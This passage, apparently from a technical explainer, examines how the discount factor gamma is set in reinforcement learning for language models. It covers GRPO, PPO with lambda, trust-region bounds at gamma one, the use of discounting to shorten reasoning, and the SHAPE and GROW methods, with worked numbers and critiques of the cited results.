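The proofs cover a simpler setting, with finite tables, exact calculations and a fixed discount function that stays below one, so the usual contraction argument applies. A further result bounds how much the values can change when the discounts change. If rewards are at most 1, there is no randomness bonus and all discounts are at most 0.9, changing the discounts by 0.001 changes the values by at most 0.1. If the discounts can reach 0.999, the bound for the same change is 1,000, which is also the largest possible value. None of the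 proofs covers a discount network that learns alongside the value networks, and there appears to be no independent replication of the experiments yet.

### A rule for language models

A fixed rule can't collapse in the same way, because it doesn't adjust the discount to reduce a loss. Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, use such a rule to train language models. It lowers the factor at each token (a word or part of a word) where the model's *entropy*, its uncertainty about what to write next, is high:

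γₜ = exp(−αHₜ)

Here Hₜ is the entropy on a scale from zero to one, and α sets the strength of the discount. The weight of each token's update is the product of all the factors up to that token. With α = 0.5 and an average entropy of 0.02, the 200th token has a weight of 0.14. The product starts at the beginning of the answer, so it resembles the γᵗ weight in the exact policy gradient more than a discount on delayed reward. One version applies the discount only to answers that score below the average for their question, so successful answers keep their full weight.

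Chawla and colleagues tested the method on 500 school mathematics problems. With a model of 3 billion parameters, the selective version and ordinary training both answered 84.6 per cent correctly. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the selective version scored 68.6 per cent and ordinary training scored 66.0 per cent, each with a margin of error of about 4 points. The selective version made rewards during training much steadier for the larger model but less steady for the smaller one. That comparison is doubtful, because the paper lists exactly the same variance for ordinary training at both model sizes, which suggests a copying error.

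## Why does language-model training usually set gamma to one, and what happens when it does not?

After a language model learns to predict text, developers often improve it with reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics questions. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) survey this kind of training in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* and report that nearly all frameworks set gamma to one and that researchers rarely try other values.

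### A step for every token

When a language model writes an answer, each token is one step. The state is the question plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. Each action simply adds its token to the state, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. The episode ends when the model writes an end marker or reaches a length limit. In many setups the only reward comes at the end, when a program checks the final answer and gives 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.

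With a gamma of one, the return from every token equals this final reward, however long the answer is. The expected return is then the probability of a correct answer, which developers also use to score the model. The evaluation factor is therefore one, the same as the guidance factor.

The discount factors that are common in games would almost erase the reward:

| Gamma | Weight of a reward 100 tokens away | 1,000 tokens away | 10,000 tokens away |
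|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

### Why training without discounting works

The length limit keeps the return finite even when gamma is one. A single final reward of 0 or 1 also has a variance of at most 0.25, however long the answer is, so the return isn't especially noisy.

The most popular methods also avoid bootstrapping, which causes much of the instability at high gammas. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If three of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.375, so every token in a correct answer gets an advantage of 0.625 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.375. No network has to estimate the value of a half-finished answer, so errors in those estimates can't build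 up. However, a mistaken step in a correct answer gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

Some developers use PPO with a value network, and they can also keep gamma at one. *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, described in the survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), sets both gamma and λ, the factor by which PPO reduces the weight of later TD errors, to one. With a gamma of one and no intermediate rewards, each TD error is the change in the estimated chance of success. Suppose the estimates are 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, and the answer is then marked correct, for a reward of 1. The errors are 0.1, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. With a λ of one, the first token is credited with their sum, 0.6, which is the final reward minus the first estimate. With a λ of zero, it is credited with only the first error, 0.1. *TPPO* (2026) uses this range of λ settings to test whether a better value network improves the credit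 that each token gets.

Lowering λ is safer than lowering gamma because it doesn't change the goal. If the value estimates were exact, any λ would give the right advantage on average, whereas a lower gamma would still favour short answers. A low λ can still harm the value network, however. At a λ of 0.95, the final reward is multiplied by about 5 × 10⁻²³ in the learning target for a token 1,000 steps earlier, so the network must learn the values of early tokens almost entirely by bootstrapping.

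*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traces PPO's failures on long reasoning to this problem and to poor initial value estimates. The paper's fix is to pretrain the value network and to set λ to one for that network but lower for the policy. On one benchmark, the two changes together raised the score from 5.6 to 41.9, while pretraining without the separate λ reached 29.4. Here λ, which acts like a discount factor, contributed to the failures, and gamma could stay at one.

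### A guarantee that fails at gamma one

Setting gamma to one does invalidate a classical guarantee. PPO descends from *trust region policy optimisation*, or TRPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy so that the update is sure not to make it worse. The size of an update is the *total variation distance*, the share of probability that moves from some actions to others. TRPO's guarantee subtracts a penalty from the predicted improvement, and the penalty is proportional to

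D²/(1 − γ)²

where D is the largest such distance in any state.

*Fibration Policy Optimization* (Li, Tsu and colleagues, 2026) derives from this guarantee a maximum distance of (1 − γ)/(8γ) per update. At a gamma of 0.99, the policy may move about 0.13 per cent of the probability in any state. At 0.999 the limit is about 0.0125 per cent, and at one it is zero, so the guarantee no longer covers any change to the policy. The paper concludes that developers should treat the limit as a setting to tune. PPO similarly clips changes in the probability of each token.

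The failure comes from the form of the guarantee. TRPO's analysis allows for episodes that never end, so it uses 1/(1 − γ) as the horizon even when the real horizon is shorter. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version for answers of at most T tokens, with no discounting. If rewards are at most 1 in absolute value, the penalty is

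2T(T − 1)D²

For a limit of 1,000 tokens, the coefficient of D² is 1,998,000. The older bound, as Qi and colleagues state it, has the same coefficient when gamma is 0.999 and advantages are at most 1, with the effective horizon in the role that the length limit has here.

This new guarantee is finite, but it allows only very small updates. To keep the penalty below 1, the most the model could gain, an update could move at most 0.07 per cent of the probability at any token in a 1,000-token answer. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that bounds growing with the square of the length are uninformative for long answers, and derives tighter ones.

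Qi and colleagues also prove a bound of four times the expected sum of the distances over all tokens, which is tighter when only a few tokens change. If one token per answer changes by 0.05 and the rest stay the same, this bound gives a penalty of 0.2, while the bound based on the largest change gives about 5,000. Guarantees are therefore possible for language models with a gamma of one, but useful ones have to account for how the changes are spread over an answer.

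Li and colleagues argue that it is impractical to keep the classical guarantee for language models by starting with a lower gamma and raising it towards one, as François-Lavet and colleagues did on Atari. The reward comes at the end and is usually all or nothing, so discounting shrinks the signal the model learns from. Changing gamma during training would also keep changing the scale of the rewards.

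This argument is not backed by an experiment, and its strength depends on the value of gamma. The Atari schedule started near 0.95, which would shrink the reward at the end of a 1,000-token answer to almost nothing by the first token. A gamma of 0.99994 would leave 94 per cent of it.

### Accuracy first, brevity second

With gammas this close to one, discounting can serve a different purpose. Ayoub and colleagues use it to shorten answers, since every extra token costs time and computing power. A correct answer of τ tokens has a discounted reward of γ^(τ − 1), which is close to 1 − (1 − γ)(τ − 1) when gamma is near one. Averaging over all answers gives

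expected discounted reward ≈ p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

where p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of the correct ones.

In this formula, the effect of length shrinks to zero as gamma approaches one, but differences in p remain, so discounting near one only breaks ties in p. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy, one that stays optimal for all gammas close enough to one, has the highest accuracy available and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers on average.

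How close to one gamma must be depends on the alternatives. Suppose one policy is right 80 per cent of the time with correct answers of 500 tokens, and another is right 79 per cent of the time with 300 tokens. The more accurate policy has the higher discounted reward only if

0.80 × γ⁴⁹⁹ > 0.79 × γ²⁹⁹

This requires 1 − γ to be below about 0.00006, an effective horizon of at least about 16,000 tokens, even though the answers are only a few hundred tokens long. At a gamma of 0.999, the policy with shorter answers would have the higher discounted return even if it were right only 66 per cent of the time.

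For long answers, the approximation breaks down before gamma gets that low. With 1,000 tokens and a gamma of 0.999, the term in square brackets is 0.001, but the true weight is 0.37. Ayoub and colleagues bound the error by roughly (1 − γ)² times half the square of the length limit, so the error is safe to ignore only when 1 − γ is much smaller than one over the length.

They also derive a general bound for gamma, but like Grand-Clément and Petrik's, it is far too close to one to use. They instead recommend lowering gamma until accuracy on the training questions starts to fall, then going back to the lowest value that preserved it.

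A small penalty per token would have a similar effect, and Ayoub and colleagues treat the two as equivalent when gamma is near one, but they can differ on hard problems. Suppose the model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem with 2,000 tokens of reasoning. A penalty of 0.00006 per token adds up to 0.12, more than the expected reward of 0.01, so giving up at once is better. With a gamma of 0.99994, trying is still worth about 0.009, because a failed attempt incurs no penalty. Discounting therefore doesn't discourage attempts that are unlikely to succeed, but it also gives the model no reason to stop when a problem is hopeless.

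### The recipe and its results

Ayoub and colleagues don't discount everything. Their reward is

R = γᴷ × (reward for correctness) + (reward for format)

where K counts only the tokens in the reasoning part of the answer. The final answer and the tags that mark its parts don't count towards K. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics questions, fell by 0.5 to 1 per cent. The model sometimes left out tags that the checking program needed, or dropped zeros from the end of long numbers.

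They also penalise the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself, because a model that shortens its answers too quickly can lose its ability to reason. Discounted answers contain fewer tokens. Where this puts discounting at a disadvantage, they adjust the number of answers per question to make the total amount of training text comparable.

The table shows results for GRPO with and without discounting, including every case where accuracy fell.

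| Model and test | Accuracy at gamma one | Accuracy with discounting | Tokens at gamma one | Tokens with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
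| Qwen2.5 14B, Olympiad | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

In all twelve comparisons, answers became 13 to 43 per cent shorter. Accuracy fell in three, by 1.2 percentage points at most. The GSM8K and MATH results are the most reliable, because they average three training runs and ten evaluations of each. The large gains on AMC and AIME probably mean little, because these tests have only 40 and 30 questions and the gains amount to about four and two more correct answers.

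The results are good evidence that mild discounting can remove unnecessary text. They don't show that any particular gamma will maintain accuracy, because Ayoub and colleagues chose each gamma to preserve accuracy in training. When they varied gamma with another model, lower values kept shortening the answers but could reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts. The answers were also fairly short, and discounting a 10,000-token answer by the same proportion as a 500-token one would require 1 − γ to be about twenty times smaller.

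GRPO can strongly favor shorter answers even when gamma is very close to one, because many versions divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group has two correct answers, one of 300 tokens and one of 500. At a gamma of 0.99994, their rewards are 0.982 and 0.970, a difference of 0.012. After the division, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if one answer had been right and the other wrong. Without discounting, both advantages would be zero. When every answer in a group is correct, setting gamma below one therefore creates a preference for brevity whose strength barely depends on gamma's exact value.

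### A factor for each stage of reasoning

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, leave the final reward undiscounted and apply a variable factor to a bonus for progress. They divide an answer into segments. At each boundary, they have the model stop reasoning and answer at once, eight times over. The share of correct answers is the *potential*, Φ, which measures how close the reasoning is to a solution. The bonus for a segment is

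F = γₖ × Φ(after) − Φ(before)

The advantage of the segment is the final reward plus 0.3 times this bonus. The factor γₖ is close to one for a very short segment and falls as the segment gets longer, down to a floor that is normally 0.9. It is a transition-dependent discount factor because it depends on how the model got from one boundary to the next.

With a discount factor of 0.9, raising the potential from 0 to 0.25 gives a bonus of 0.225, while raising it from 0.75 to 1 gives only 0.15. Keeping the potential at 1 for another long segment gives a bonus of −0.1. The model therefore gains most from early breakthroughs and loses reward if it keeps writing after it has found the solution.

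Ai and colleagues trained three models and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. Their method raised average accuracy by about 3 percentage points over GRPO and shortened answers by 23 to 32 per cent. GRPO's answers often reached the length limit on hard problems, and the new method largely prevented this. None of the reported variants sets the discount factor to one, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from discounting and how much from the progress bonus. On AIME 2024, a fixed factor of 0.9 gave slightly lower accuracy and 13 per cent longer answers than the length-dependent factor, which suggests that making the factor depend on length mainly shortens answers.

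Performance collapsed when Ai and colleagues lowered the floor to 0.7, and the model cut its reasoning short. They explain this by the sign of the bonus. Suppose a segment raises the potential from 5/8 to 7/8, which is real progress. Its bonus is positive only if

γₖ > (5/8)/(7/8) = 5/7 ≈ 0.714

With a discount factor of 0.8, the bonus is 0.075, but at 0.7 it is −0.0125, so the model is penalized for making progress. The strictest case is a rise from 7/8 to 1, which needs a factor above 0.875, so a minimum of 0.9 is enough.

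The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't make collapse inevitable below 0.875, although Ai and colleagues claim it does. A floor of 0.8 also breaks their condition, yet it appears to have lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by less than one percentage point. One reason may be that only long segments reach the floor. The negative bonus is also small: at 0.7 it lowers the advantage by about 0.004 in the example, while a correct final answer adds 1. Keeping a potential of 1 through a long segment brings a larger penalty, 0.09, so the general pressure to stop early may matter more than the change of sign.

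### Discounting per action

When a language model acts as an agent, a step can be a whole interaction with the environment. *GROW* (Wu, Luo et al., 2026) used a gamma of 0.995 per interaction to train a model that plays Minecraft from screen images. A successful run ends with a reward of 1, which is discounted to 0.61 for an action 100 interactions before the end and to 0.13 for one 400 interactions before it. Applying the same gamma to every token would shrink these rewards much faster, because each interaction can involve many tokens.

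The method compares each action's reward with the average over all actions in a group of runs. Suppose every run lasts 400 interactions and half of them succeed. The average is 0.22, so roughly the first 95 actions of a successful run have a negative advantage. In expectation this does little harm, because actions in failed runs have an even lower advantage of −0.22 before scaling. But early decisions are harder to learn from a small number of runs, because the difference in reward between success and failure is only 0.13 for the first action, compared with 1 for the last.
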